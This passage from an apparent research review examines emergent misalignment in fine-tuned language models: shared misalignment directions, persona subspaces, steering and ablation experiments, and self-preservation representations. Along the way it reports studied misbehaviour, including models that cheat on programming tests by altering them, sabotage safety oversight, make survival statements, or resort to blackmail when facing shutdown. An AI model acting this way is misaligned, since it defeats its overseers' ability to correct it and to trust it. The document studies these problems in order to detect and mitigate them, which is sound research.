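This is strong evidence for the causal claim, but it covers only one disposition in one base model. *Actionable Activation Directions for Detecting and Mitigating Emergent Misalignment* (2026) describes the result as convergence within a single architecture. The format of the training data may also matter. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) found cosines of about 0.8 among models trained on advice or ordinary chat, but much lower cosines when one of the models was trained on code.

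Steering has similarly broad effects in a newer model. In *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026) derived steering vectors from fine-tuning Qwen3.5-27B on insecure code. The vectors raised the rate of harmful answers in all 16 categories tested, although the tests measured compliance with harmful requests rather than unprompted harmful behavior.

### The fine-tuning writes in a different direction

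One might expect the fine-tuning to work by writing this direction into the residual stream. A rank-1 adapter makes that easy to check, because it adds

$$(a \cdot x)\,b$$

to a layer's output. Here $x$ is the layer's input, $a$ determines how strongly the adapter responds to it, and $b$ is the adapter's output direction. Soligo and colleagues compared the adapter's direction with the misalignment direction and found a cosine of 0.04. That is 2.9 standard deviations above chance, but it means that the two directions share only 0.16% of their squared length.

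The adapter's update is still connected to the misalignment direction. When Soligo and colleagues removed that direction from the update, the rate of misaligned answers fell from 17% to 13%. The removed component made up almost none of the update's length but accounted for nearly a quarter of its effect. By layer 40, the downstream difference vectors had converged to a cosine similarity of 0.42. The adapter seems to push activations in a direction that later layers partly convert into the misalignment direction.

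This is an example of the problem with low cosines. Researchers can get two nearly perpendicular vectors for the same disposition in the same model, depending on whether they look at what fine-tuning adds to the model or at what distinguishes the answers.

Separately trained models also seem to share some of the components involved in misalignment. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* selected five attention heads, the units that carry information between tokens, in each misaligned model. Restoring these heads' original contributions reduced misalignment more than restoring random heads. At three locations that the models had in common, activations from one model could partly replace those of another. If the models had learned exactly the same thing, we would expect the replacement to work completely.

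### The toxic persona in GPT-4o

Wang and colleagues reached a similar result by starting with a sparse autoencoder rather than a contrast between good and bad answers. They trained it on the activations of GPT-4o's middle layer over pretraining text, which gave them 2.1 million features. They then ran 44 test questions through the model before and after fine-tuning on bad advice or insecure code, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had increased. They steered the original GPT-4o with 1,000 of the high-ranking features and kept the ten that produced the most misalignment while leaving at least 90% of the answers coherent.

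The villain feature described earlier, which Wang and colleagues call the "toxic persona", had the strongest control over misalignment but ranked only tenth by increase in activation. Steering towards it made the original model answer like a comically evil character. Steering away from it reduced misalignment in the fine-tuned models, but OpenAI reports almost complete suppression only in the model trained on insecure code, not in the one trained on bad legal advice. If this feature were the only cause of the misalignment, steering away from it should have worked as well in the legal model.

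The increase in the feature's activation also perfectly separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones in the main set of experiments. When Wang and colleagues mixed bad examples with good ones, the feature became noticeably more active at 5% bad data, but the models' answers didn't test as misaligned until the share was somewhere between 25% and 75%. A single direction can reveal a change that ordinary testing misses, though only for a kind of misalignment that the researchers already knew about.

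The other nine features complicate the picture. Several respond to sarcasm, and the ten directions are more similar to each other than random features are, without being equivalent. They also affect behaviour differently:

| Feature | Text that activates it | Connection with behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic persona | Quotations from morally questionable characters | Steering increases illegal recommendations but not factual errors |
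| Sarcasm and satire | Sarcasm in reported speech | Steering increases factual errors; more active after training on obviously wrong advice |
| Sarcasm in fiction | Sarcastic remarks by fictional characters | Has the strongest control over absurd answers; more active after training on obviously wrong advice |
| Understatement | Stories that play down serious events | More active after training on subtly wrong advice |

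The mix of features depends on the training data, and the insecure-code model has the most unusual mix. It is also more likely to mention a desire for control, while models trained on bad advice are more likely to harm the user with further bad advice. Steering with any single feature does not reproduce any model's pattern of misbehaviour. Wang and colleagues compared absurd answers using only one training run per dataset, so that part of the evidence is suggestive.

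Several of the ten features could be fragments of one broad disposition, because a sparse autoencoder splits activations finely. But the features differ in their effects as well as their labels, which is hard to reconcile with a strict single axis. The results fit better with a common factor plus specific parts, where the toxic persona lies close to the common factor and the sarcastic features contribute effects of their own.

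### Why training might prefer the general solution

A model trained on bad medical advice could learn to give bad advice only about medicine and behave well everywhere else. It could also learn to behave badly in general. Both solutions fit the training data, which contains no examples outside medicine that would penalise the general one. This leaves open why training so often produces the general solution.

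A simplified rank-1 adapter suggests an answer. Suppose every prompt's activation $x$ is the sum of a part common to all prompts, with length 10, and a perpendicular part for its topic, with length 2. The adapter responds with strength $a \cdot x$, which must equal 1 on medical prompts. The shortest $a$ that works has length $1/\sqrt{104}$, or about 0.1. It points mostly along the common part, so the response to a prompt on an unrelated topic is $100/104$, or 0.96. To have no response on other topics, $a$ must point only along the medical part, which requires a length of 0.5. In this example, the narrow solution takes an update about five times as large as the general one for the same result on the training data.

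Real networks aren't this simple, but measurements support the same conclusion. *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* (2026), by Soligo and colleagues, compares the efficiency and stability of general and narrow solutions. Roughly, a solution is efficient if a small change to the weights greatly reduces the training loss (the measure of error that training minimises), and stable if small disturbances to the weights don't undo it. According to the summary in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), by Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, the general solution was much easier to reach.

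Zhang and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice with several schedules for raising and lowering the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to see whether any led to a solution with less broad misalignment. They searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better alignment than the other. The largest such gap was small and shrank as they asked more test questions, as one would expect if it were mostly sampling noise. But changing the schedule is a fairly mild intervention. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the runs may all have reached the same solution, so the experiment can't rule out a narrow solution that would need stronger pressure to find.

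The toy calculation explains why a change spreads from medicine to other topics, but not why training on bad advice makes a model enthusiastic about robbing banks. That happens only if the direction $b$ affects many kinds of behaviour. Wang and colleagues propose that pretraining produces such directions in the form of personas. Strengthening a persona that gives bad advice makes the training examples more probable, but it also strengthens the persona's other habits.

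Wang and colleagues found that a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had never trained to refuse harmful requests became about as misaligned as the ordinary version after fine-tuning on bad advice. The misalignment in those experiments therefore can't come mainly from the loss of refusal training that had kept bad behaviour in check. Safety training may matter more under reinforcement learning, where a version of the reasoning model o3-mini without it became considerably more misaligned than the standard version.

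The reinforcement learning result also helps answer the objection that a fine-tuned model might pick up malice from the wording of its training answers. In the usual experiments, another language model writes those answers after researchers tell it to be wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the model has no such answers to copy, and broad misalignment still appears. In their written reasoning, some of these models referred to themselves as an alternative persona, such as "AntiGPT" or a "bad boy". Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that general misalignment is easy to specify because the model already represents it.

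### A persona subspace from before the harmful training

Soligo and colleagues computed their direction from models that were already misaligned, so the fine-tuning might have created the direction, which would then have no role in the original model. To test whether the structure comes first, Nadaf, an independent researcher, extracted it from the instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-14B before any harmful training.

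The method compares a model's activations on the same text under two descriptions of the text's author. The model first answers a question under a neutral prompt. It then reads that answer twice, once after a system prompt describing "a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance" and once after a prompt describing a cautious and helpful writer. Because the answer is the same both times, any difference in the activations comes from the system prompts, which differ in wording as well as in the character they describe.

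Nadaf did this with 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. For each domain, the four directions that captured the most of these differences form a rank-4 subspace, a four-dimensional slice of the 5,120-dimensional activation space. The overlap between two domains is the average squared cosine of their principal angles:

$$\Omega = \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\cos^2\theta_i$$

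The overlap between two subspaces is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are perpendicular. Random four-dimensional subspaces would have an average overlap of $4/5120$, or 0.00078. The average over all pairs of domains was 0.513, which corresponds to angles of roughly 45 degrees. Code also fit the pattern, and its overlap with medicine was 0.479.

That is 657 times chance, but random subspaces are a weak baseline. Nadaf built two more sets of subspaces the same way, one from contrasts in style, such as formal against casual, and one from contrasts in topic. For each kind of contrast, he combined the four domains into a shared eight-dimensional core, then measured how much of the persona core lay inside the style and topic cores.

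| Contrast | Overlap between domains | Share of the persona core inside its core |
|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | – |
| Style | 0.801 | 0.182 |
| Topic | 0.455 | 0.097 |
| Chance | 0.0008 | 0.0016 |

The style subspaces overlap more than the persona subspaces, and even the topic subspaces overlap more than 500 times above chance. The figure of 657 is therefore weak evidence about personas in particular. As Nadaf points out, formality looks much the same in medicine and in code, so its subspaces would overlap even if it had nothing to do with misalignment. The last column is more useful because it shows that about 82% of the persona core lies outside the style core and 90% lies outside the topic core, so the persona isn't just a manner of writing or a choice of subject. It does have a stylistic part, since its overlap of 0.182 with the style core is far above chance. The persona prompts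 also share a carrier sentence, which could account for some of the overlap between domains.

#### Removing and injecting the subspace

Nadaf then tested whether the subspace has a causal role by removing its layer 18, 24 and 30 versions from the activations throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. Without the removal, 27.7% of the model's answers were misaligned. The removal lowered this to zero on all 83 groups of test questions, while removing random subspaces of the same rank left the rate at 27.5%.

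Adding the subspace to the original model had the opposite effect. As the strength increased, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8% and 45.4%, while at least 98% of the answers remained coherent. Random vectors of the same length had no effect. At the highest of these strengths, the original model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one on seven of the eight standard questions.

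The drop to zero is limited evidence, because the model also stopped giving the bad medical advice it was being trained to give. Its score for this narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to 0.000. If the model never learned the narrow behaviour, it had nothing to generalise, so the experiment can't show that the subspace is specifically what makes the behaviour spread. Nadaf computed the narrow and broad scores from the same alignment ratings, so they were almost bound to fall together. He also says that removing the subspace may have left the model unable to represent bad characters of any kind.

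Drake and Eberstadt's work gives some reason to think misalignment can be separated from the skill that fine-tuning teaches. According to Nadaf, they ablated a persona direction throughout LoRA fine-tuning, and misalignment fell from 4.75% to 1.6% while the model kept the narrow coding skill. Ablating a random direction left the rate at 4.4%. The rates are low and the reduction is incomplete, but this is the cleaner test of whether narrow training produces broader misalignment through a persona direction.

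The injection experiment avoids the problem because it involves no training, and it is good evidence that the original model contains something sufficient for broad misalignment. But the injected vectors come from telling the model that a reckless and harmful author is speaking, so the reckless and harmful answers they produce are unsurprising. The result doesn't establish that fine-tuning uses the same structure.

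Nadaf tested that link more directly in a third experiment, letting the harmful fine-tuning run normally and removing the subspace only when the finished model answered questions. This eliminated 36% of the misalignment (confidence interval 17% to 52%). Soligo and colleagues had eliminated nearly all of it by removing a single direction, but they took that direction from a misaligned model and removed it at every layer. The studies also used different questions and judges, so the percentages aren't directly comparable. The gap could mean that fine-tuning also causes misalignment in ways that don't involve the pre-existing persona, or only that removing the subspace at three layers, as Nadaf did, is a weaker intervention.

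#### How much the separately trained models share

Nadaf also measured how fine-tuning had shifted the activations of three published models, one trained on bad medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports recommendations. Their shifts shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90. Random adapters put through the same analysis scored 0.11, which is a more demanding baseline than random directions. However, the same research group made all three datasets, and all consist of bad advice, so a model trained on something very different might not shift the same way.

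The similarity extended to behaviour. Training on bad financial advice made misaligned answers more likely on medical questions, and training on bad medical advice did the same for financial ones. On a logarithmic scale, the first effect was almost five times as large as the second (51 against 11). This difference is compatible with a single common axis, because one dataset may move the model further along it than the other.

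Evidence from the start of training is weaker. Nadaf calculated how the first update would change the probability of misaligned answers. In 69% of the groups of questions, an update on insecure code favoured misaligned answers more than an update on the same code presented as teaching material. The difference was only about 7% of the effect the two updates shared, and an update on harmless chat had a larger effect than either. Most of this early movement therefore has nothing to do with malicious intent. After full training, the models trained on insecure code were no more misaligned than those trained on the educational version, so their answers didn't show the original contrast that defines emergent misalignment.

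These results come from one model at one size. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a version already trained as an assistant, so we don't know whether it comes from human writing or from that later training. The subspace also overlaps with a direction for the model's normal assistant character, at an average cosine of 0.565. To test whether this overlap explained the main result, Nadaf made the subspace perpendicular to the assistant direction and repeated the removal. Misalignment again fell to zero.

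### A subspace is not an axis

Nadaf removed all four dimensions of the subspace at once, so the experiment doesn't show whether removing just one would have been enough. If a model represented recklessness, cruelty, dishonesty and contempt along four perpendicular directions, removing a subspace that contained them all would suppress all four traits even though they shared no direction.

The spread of the differences within each domain gives a rough idea of how close the subspace is to a line. Nadaf reports this spread as a stable rank, the total squared length of the differences divided by the part along their main direction. The stable rank would be 1 if every difference lay on the same axis. The measured values are between 2.01 and 2.33, so the main direction accounts for 43% to 50% of the total squared length. But each domain's data combine differences from 24 layers, and a trait that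 occupies a single direction at each layer could look multidimensional if that direction changes from layer to layer. The measured values are therefore compatible with either one axis per layer or several separate traits.

Soligo and colleagues also allow for more than one dimension. They note that a single direction can be effective even if the underlying representation is more complex, and they used the same method to find separate vectors for particular kinds of misalignment. Ablating the general direction may work because each kind depends partly on a shared component, which again resembles a common factor more than a single axis.

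The larger gap is that these experiments barely measured self-preservation, power-seeking or resistance to correction. The training data contain bad advice and insecure code. Nadaf's prompts contrast a reckless writer with a careful one, and recklessness does not necessarily imply self-preservation. Most of Wang and colleagues' 44 test questions are about health, unethical or dangerous schemes, and the model's opinions. Five are about power, for example what the model would do as ruler of the world, but none of the categories covers shutdown or correction. Wang and colleagues also count a wish for more power as misaligned only if the answer is malicious or illegal.

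A smaller experiment by Wang and colleagues comes closer to testing resistance to correction. They trained GPT-4o to cheat on programming tests, for instance by altering the tests. The model scored 0% on the main measure of misalignment, but its toxic-persona feature became more active, and it was more willing to disable safety oversight when doing so helped with an assigned goal. Steering ordinary GPT-4o towards the toxic persona also increased this sabotage of oversight, so the feature affects a behaviour outside the set used to find it. However, a different feature, which responds to descriptions of crimes, increased sabotage the most. In these scenarios, the oversight obstructs a task, and nobody is trying to retrain the model or switch it off.

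## Evidence that different harmful training data produce different misaligned personas

Misaligned copies of a model that give misaligned answers at the same overall rate don't reliably misbehave in the same ways, and their misalignment directions don't reliably come close to coinciding. Both would be expected if emergent misalignment ran along a single axis, because the copies would then differ only in how far training had moved them along it.

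### Different behaviour at the same rate

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* that scores eight kinds of misbehaviour separately, including deception, discrimination, sycophancy and hostility to humans. They fine-tuned eight open models with LoRA on each of 13 datasets and compared the 104 resulting models with the originals, using questions from outside the training domain. On the eight questions that most studies use, training on insecure code and training on one set of bad maths answers both gave an average misalignment rate of zero. But on the new benchmark, the insecure code raised discrimination by 0.18 and the maths data raised deception by 0.31, on a scale where 0 means no change and 1 means the worst possible result.

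Across the 104 models, the overall rate still accounted for about 60% of the variance in the behaviour profiles. It accounted for more than three quarters of the variance in hostility to humans but only 28% in deception. A common factor plus specific parts would produce this pattern. The deception figures need careful interpretation because the original models already scored as deceptive on 46% to 70% of the relevant questions. The scale measures each increase as a share of the room left above that level, so a rise from 60% to 72% counts as 0.30. Domingues and colleagues also trained each combination only once, and their eight behaviours don't include self-preservation, power-seeking or resistance to correction.

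Misaligned models also differ in how they describe themselves. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on six harmful datasets. They then showed each model descriptions of an aligned and a misaligned AI system and asked which it resembled more. The models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice chose the misaligned system in at least 96% of trials. Those trained on insecure code or on bad security or legal advice chose the aligned system every time. However, the security and legal models gave at least one harmful answer in ten attempts to more than 90% of test questions.

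The models differed in the same way when they judged their own answers. Each model saw one of its own answers beside an opposite answer and picked the one it was more likely to produce. When its own answer was very harmful, the financial model picked it 99% of the time, while the insecure-code model did so only 14% of the time.

If a single axis set both behaviour and self-assessment, a model couldn't act badly and call itself good. In a preliminary analysis, Weckauff and colleagues found that the directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment were nearly perpendicular in each of the six models, so training could change one without the other. But classifiers that detected harmful behaviour in one model's activations also worked well on the other models. The models may therefore share a representation of harmful behaviour and differ in what else training associated with it.

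### Cosines between four misalignment directions

Drake and Eberstadt fine-tuned four copies of Qwen2.5-32B, one each on insecure code, bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports recommendations. They computed a misalignment direction from each copy, then computed whitened cosines between the four directions, expressed in the activations of the shared base model.

| Pair of directions | Whitened cosine |
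|---|---|
| Code and medical | 0.27 |
| Medical and financial | 0.12 |
| Code and sports | 0.11 |
| Medical and sports | 0.10 |
| Financial and sports | 0.04 |
| Code and financial | 0.03 |
| Code and code, retrained with another seed | 0.75–0.84 |

The last row gives the ceiling, measured from training runs that differ only in their random seed. If the medical direction varies as much between seeds as the code direction does, correcting for this variation raises 0.27 only to about 0.34. The best single axis through the four directions would account for about 34% of their variance, compared with 25% if the four were perpendicular.

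All six pairs of directions overlap more than a control comparison with a sentiment direction, so they aren't completely separate. Drake and Eberstadt describe a partly shared subspace in which each dataset has its own largely distinct direction, so even emergent misalignment is far from having a single direction.

These numbers rest on few training runs, and variation between runs matters more than the number of answers behind each direction. Each direction comes from only 38 to 177 misaligned answers, but splitting the answers in half and comparing the two estimates gave a reliability of about 0.98. The overlap between the code and medical directions, however, ranged from 0.18 to 0.30 when the code direction came from four different seeds. Drake and Eberstadt didn't repeat this test for the three advice datasets, and they warn against interpreting the order of the five weak pairs.

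The choice of metric has an even larger effect. The raw cosine between the financial and sports directions is 0.57, so about a third of one direction's squared length lies along the other. Whitening reduces the cosine to 0.04 and the share to 0.2%, so almost all the overlap lies along high-variance axes. These axes may carry something incidental, such as tone. But a real disposition that affected nearly everything a model wrote would also produce a lot of variance, and whitening would shrink that too.

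The code direction also came from a LoRA fine-tune, while the other three came from full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights. Drake and Eberstadt had to use LoRA for code because full fine-tuning on insecure code produced almost no misaligned answers to average. They argue that the training method can't explain the pattern. If it did, the three directions from full fine-tuning would cluster together, but the largest overlap is between the LoRA direction and one of those three. This is a good argument against the method creating similarity, but full fine-tuning could still push directions apart, which would lower the cosines among the three advice directions.

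*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports an even sharper separation, with nearly perpendicular misalignment directions for different domains, and concludes that no single "evilness" vector exists across them. However, the models in that study became misaligned after training on aligned data, which may work differently from training on harmful data. The reported cosine similarities between directions are also averages over all layers, including any where the directions separate good and bad answers poorly.

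### Removing another dataset's direction

Drake and Eberstadt also tested whether ablating one dataset's direction affects a model trained on another. In the medical model from the ablation experiment described earlier, ablating the code direction didn't remove the misalignment, and neither did ablating a random direction, which left the rate of misaligned answers at about 22%. Ablating the model's own direction in the most effective band of layers cut the rate from 21.4% to 9.8%. Ablating it at every layer cut the rate to 3.1% but made the answers less coherent.

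This counts against a strong shared axis but says little about a weak one. Suppose the misalignment lies along the medical direction $v$, and the experiment ablates another direction $u$ that has a raw cosine of $c$ with it. A shift of size $a$ along $v$ then becomes

$$a - (ac)c = a(1-c^2)$$

so the ablation removes a fraction $c^2$ of the shift. If $c$ were 0.8, it would remove 64%. If the effect on behaviour were proportional, the rate would fall by about seven percentage points, which a test with 800 answers would detect. If $c$ were 0.27, the ablation would remove 7%, for a fall of less than one point. The standard error at this sample size is about 1.4 points, so nobody would notice. The experiment also used one training run and only one foreign direction.

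Li and colleagues ran a similar test on Olmo-3.1-32B, another open model. Ablating the medical model's own direction reduced its misalignment from 4.48% to 1.30%, but ablating the direction taken from an insecure-code model raised it to 15.28%. They take this as evidence that no single direction works for all training data.

A simpler explanation for the increase may be that ablation sets the component along a direction to zero, which isn't necessarily neutral. For example, if ordinary answers have a component of −3 along the code direction, where positive values mean misaligned, setting it to zero moves the model 3 units towards misalignment. Li and colleagues didn't test this explanation. If it is right, the code direction does affect the medical model's behaviour, and the failed ablation is only weak evidence that the two kinds of misalignment are unrelated.

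### Profanity and bad advice

Hunter, in a draft on the forum LessWrong, compared steering vectors from six misaligned versions of Llama-3.1-8B. One research group had trained three of them, on bad medical, financial and sports advice, and the fourth was another researcher's independent replication of the medical model. Hunter trained the other two, one on malicious data and one on helpful answers full of profanity. The profanity model became verbally aggressive, though most of its answers still contained useful information.

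The vectors formed three groups. The two medical vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85, the financial and sports vectors 0.75, and the profanity and malicious vectors 0.41. Similarities between the groups were near zero or negative, including −0.24 between medical and profanity. The first principal component accounted for 48.5% of the variance, but it mostly separated the groups rather than reflecting a shared axis. The medical vectors lay on its positive side, the profanity and malicious vectors on its negative side, and the financial and sports vectors near zero.

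When used for steering, Hunter's profanity vectors were 57% to 64% effective on the other group's bad-advice models, while that group's vectors were only 12% to 15% effective on Hunter's models. Hunter suggests that training on profanity changes the model's persona in a more general way than training on bad advice does. Alternatively, a vector for verbal aggression might make almost any version of Llama score as misaligned, whatever its earlier training. In either case, Hunter's vectors changed the advice models' behaviour despite being nearly perpendicular to the advice vectors, which counts against Hunter's conclusion that the mechanisms are independent.

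As controls, Hunter used the original Llama and several aligned fine-tunes, and an earlier post, *There are at least 2 emergent misalignment directions*, mentions vectors for each model's capabilities as a further check. When a reader objected that differences between seeds could produce the clusters, Hunter pointed out that two medical models trained by different people had similar vectors. This is good evidence that the medical vector is reproducible, but none of the other four datasets had a second run, so the low cosine similarity between the profanity and medical vectors has no such support.

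Hunter also took each vector from the layer where it steered best. That layer varied slightly between models, which could lower the cosine similarities between groups. Both stylistic vectors came from one person's training procedure, so the effect of the data type can't be fully separated from the effect of who trained the model. The draft's introduction describes a dominant shared component, but its results contradict this. Hunter later withdrew a version for revision. The findings are suggestive and deserve a replication, but they are much weaker evidence than the larger studies provide.

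### Why the directions converge in some studies and not in others

Soligo and colleagues found cosines above 0.8 between directions from different datasets, and Drake and Eberstadt found cosines near 0.1. The figures are less contradictory than they look, because the two groups used different metrics, training methods and models. The studies with comparable pairs show how much these choices matter:

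| Training sets compared | Model | Study | Raw cosine | Whitened cosine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical and unpopular aesthetic tastes | Qwen2.5-32B | Li and colleagues | 0.80 | – |
| Medical and financial | Olmo-3.1-32B | Li and colleagues | 0.77 | – |
| Financial and sports | Llama-3.1-8B | Hunter | 0.75 | – |
| Financial and sports | Qwen2.5-32B | Drake and Eberstadt | 0.57 | 0.04 |
| Medical advice and the same advice as code | Qwen2.5-32B | Li and colleagues | 0.46 | – |
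| Medical and insecure code | Olmo-3.1-32B | Li and colleagues | −0.04 | – |
| Medical and insecure code | Qwen2.5-32B | Drake and Eberstadt | – | 0.27 |

#### Raw and whitened cosines

Drake and Eberstadt showed that whitening can remove nearly all of a large raw overlap. No one has yet whitened the directions with cosines above 0.8, so whether their overlap would shrink as much is unknown. Even if it did, ablating a direction found with one dataset could still work on a model trained on another. Ablation and steering act on raw activations, so two directions that overlap only along high-variance axes can still be substituted for each other.

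The choice of metric can't fully explain the conflicting results. Hunter found that the medical and financial directions were close to perpendicular without any whitening, while Li and colleagues found a raw cosine of 0.77 for the same two kinds of advice. Both used datasets from the same research group, so the difference must come from the base model, the choice of layer or some other part of the procedure.

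#### The format of the training data

Li and colleagues tested the effect of format by rewriting datasets without changing their content. For example, they turned a bad answer about blood donation into a function that returns the same answer. The direction from the medical dataset had a similarity of 0.46 to the direction from its rewritten version, but 0.80 to the direction from a harmless dataset of odd musical and artistic preferences in ordinary chat format. Changing the format also cut the rate of misalignment by about half on average. Part of the similarity among the directions from advice-trained models therefore seems to come from the format of their training data.

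Format doesn't explain all the results either. If it did, code and medical advice would be the least similar pair. They are in Olmo, but they are the most similar pair in Drake and Eberstadt's models. Weckauff and colleagues' legal-advice model also describes itself as the insecure-code model does, rather than as the other advice models do.

Li and colleagues found that test questions produced more evil answers when their activations in the original model were closer to those of the training data. The rank correlation between distance and evil averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The researchers see this as an argument against a general misalignment direction, but a single direction could produce the same pattern. In the rank-1 adapter described earlier, the vector $a$ determines which prompts trigger the change and $b$ determines what the change is. If different datasets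 taught different versions of $a$ but nearly the same $b$, misalignment would be strongest near the training data even though it always ran along one direction.

#### The starting checkpoint

Soligo and colleagues' models all started from one checkpoint, so, as Nadaf points out, the convergence is among updates to a common starting point. Sharing a checkpoint may have raised the cosine similarities, but Hunter's models and the four in Drake and Eberstadt's comparison also had a common origin, and their directions still diverged. A shared checkpoint therefore limits how far the convergence result generalises, but it can't explain why the studies disagree.

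The direction differs between checkpoints in the same model family. The whitened cosine of 0.31 mentioned earlier compares Drake and Eberstadt's directions from the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-32B, and it is about as low as the figure for code and medical advice. The directions still had some effect when moved between models. Injecting one into a model that shared only its pretraining with the source model produced 2.83% misaligned answers across three seeds, against about 1.1% for random directions. Drake and Eberstadt left out a fourth seed because its source model gave only one misaligned answer, too few to compute a direction. The effect is small, but it shows that a modest whitened cosine doesn't rule out some common function.

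#### LoRA and full fine-tuning

Whether insecure code misaligns a model depends on the training method. In Qwen2.5-32B, LoRA at rank 32 produced 3.4% misaligned answers, while full fine-tuning on the same data produced 0.3%, and the difference held across four more seeds. In a separate series of single runs, raising the LoRA rank from 1 to 64 reduced the rate from 10.4% to 1.3%. By contrast, bad medical advice produced about 22% misaligned answers even under full fine-tuning.

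The two methods also shift activations in different directions. The shift had a cosine of +0.17 with the misalignment direction for rank-1 LoRA and −0.10 for full fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning on secure code shifted activations away from this direction by nearly the same amount, so the negative sign comes from the method, not the insecure code.

Drake and Eberstadt suggest that a low-rank (LoRA) update has too little capacity to learn insecure coding as a separate skill, so training strengthens an existing persona that is somewhat disposed to write such code. Full fine-tuning has enough capacity to learn the skill by itself. They think bad medical advice is already close to general misbehaviour, so learning it produces broad misalignment under either method. If this account is right, low-rank updates would tend to converge on a common direction, and full fine-tuning could more easily produce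 distinct ones. That could explain much of the gap between Drake and Eberstadt's cosines and those of Soligo and colleagues. But the account is a conjecture. Drake and Eberstadt call their geometric measure of distance weak, and they didn't train a LoRA model on medical advice, so they couldn't compare its direction with the one from full fine-tuning.

#### Model size and family

LoRA training on insecure code misaligned the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 much more than the 7- and 14-billion-parameter versions, whose misalignment rates stayed at or below about 2% at every LoRA rank. These rates don't measure the angles between directions. Model size is unlikely to explain why the directions diverge, because Li and colleagues found a raw cosine of 0.80 in a model of the same size and family as Drake and Eberstadt's.

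The model's family may matter more. Full fine-tuning on insecure code made GPT-4o misaligned in Wang and colleagues' experiments, but not Qwen2.5-32B. Drake and Eberstadt hypothesise that insecure code lies closer to general misbehaviour in GPT-4o's representations, but they can't inspect that model to check. They also trained Gemma-2-27B, which then wrote about twice as much insecure code as before. Its rate of misaligned answers rose only from 0.5% to 1.7%, a difference that could be due to chance.

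#### Which directions researchers removed

The ablation results conflict less than they appear to, because they come from different pairings of training data. Soligo and colleagues' ablation worked across models trained on different kinds of advice, while both failures involved a code direction and a model trained on medical advice. Removing the financial direction from Drake and Eberstadt's medical model would be more informative. The whitened cosine between the financial and medical directions is only 0.12, so a large drop in misalignment would mean that whitening had hidden an overlap that affects behaviour. If the raw cosine was high but the misalignment stayed, the two kinds of bad advice would have separate mechanisms.

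## Whether survival and power-seeking separate from evil and emergent misalignment

Little of the training data behind the misalignment directions compared so far concerned shutdown or power, so the angles between those directions can't show whether self-preservation and power-seeking belong to the same structure. The most direct test would be to build all the directions in one model with one method and compute the cosine between each pair. No study appears to have published these cosines, or even a single one between a self-preservation direction and an evil or emergent-misalignment direction. The available evidence is mostly about behaviour, including whether one disposition can change while another stays the same.

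### Which directions researchers have compared

In the original Llama 2 study, Panickssery and colleagues made both a survival vector and a corrigibility vector but didn't compare them. They computed cosines between vectors for the same behaviour at different layers, and between vectors from the base and chat versions of the model. They scored each steered answer only for the behaviour its vector targeted. Scoring answers for both behaviours wouldn't have separated them cleanly anyway, because the survival scale rates how comfortable the model is with being "deactivated or altered by humans", and an answer that accepts alteration is also corrigible.

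Studies that cover more traits also leave out some that this comparison needs. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) applies the persona-vector method to 53 traits in two open models, including evil but not self-preservation, power-seeking or corrigibility. *Intrinsic Guardrails* maps evil alongside the Big Five and the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy), and reports that the arrangement of these traits hardly changes when fine-tuning misaligns a model. Machiavellianism is close to power-seeking, but the study doesn't name survival as one of its traits. The seven-trait matrix from Nghiem and colleagues includes power-seeking and corrigibility but not self-preservation or evil.

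*When Personas Become Self-Relevant* (2026), a one-person project for a three-day research sprint, studied a self-preservation direction in Llama-3.1-8B. It derived the direction by contrasting two system prompts, one that ties the model closely to its assistant persona and one that detaches it, and then measured how far threats such as shutdown or replacement push the activations along that direction. The average push was 1.533 with no system prompt and 0.790 with the detached prompt, so the response to threats depends partly on how the model relates to its persona. But the direction came from the same contrast in prompts, so the detached prompt was likely to affect the measurement. The project also had no evil direction, so we don't know whether an evil reading would have fallen too.

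### Survival statements and blackmail in Gemma

*Disentangling Self-Preservation in Language Models*, a 2026 ICML workshop paper, examines what suppresses survival statements in Google's open model Gemma-3-27B-it. It compares a self-preservation representation with the refusal direction, the assistant axis (a direction for the model's normal assistant character) and a vector derived from responses to Zen koans (short, paradoxical teaching texts).

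Ablating the refusal direction raised the share of responses that affirmed self-preservation from 11.4% to 61.4%. Suppressing the assistant axis shifted responses the same way, through a mechanism the paper calls orthogonal. These results give limited support to the causal claim, because they show that directions built for other purposes can control what a model says about survival.

The survival statements Gemma makes after its refusal direction is ablated are weaker evidence about Gemma's goals, because a model that can no longer refuse may simply agree with whatever a question suggests. Questions that invite the model to say it is indifferent to shutdown would help rule this out. Even if the statements reflect more than agreement, they don't have to come from an evil character. The refusal direction also controls whether a model complies with harmful requests, so ablating it could release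 survival statements and harmful answers together even if the model represents survival and malice separately. Also, if "orthogonal" means only that two directions are perpendicular, they could still interact in later layers, as Wollschläger and colleagues showed for refusal.

The koan vector reduced blackmail by 46 percentage points in a scenario where the model faces shutdown and replacement. It also lowered the score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by 2.4 points. According to the paper, this vector is structurally separate from the self-preservation representation, so the reduction works through neither self-preservation nor refusal. If that is right, blackmail in a shutdown scenario is a poor measure of the self-preservation direction alone. But the comparison doesn't include an evil direction, so we can't tell whether the koan vector makes the model less malicious, calmer or less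 responsive to the situation.

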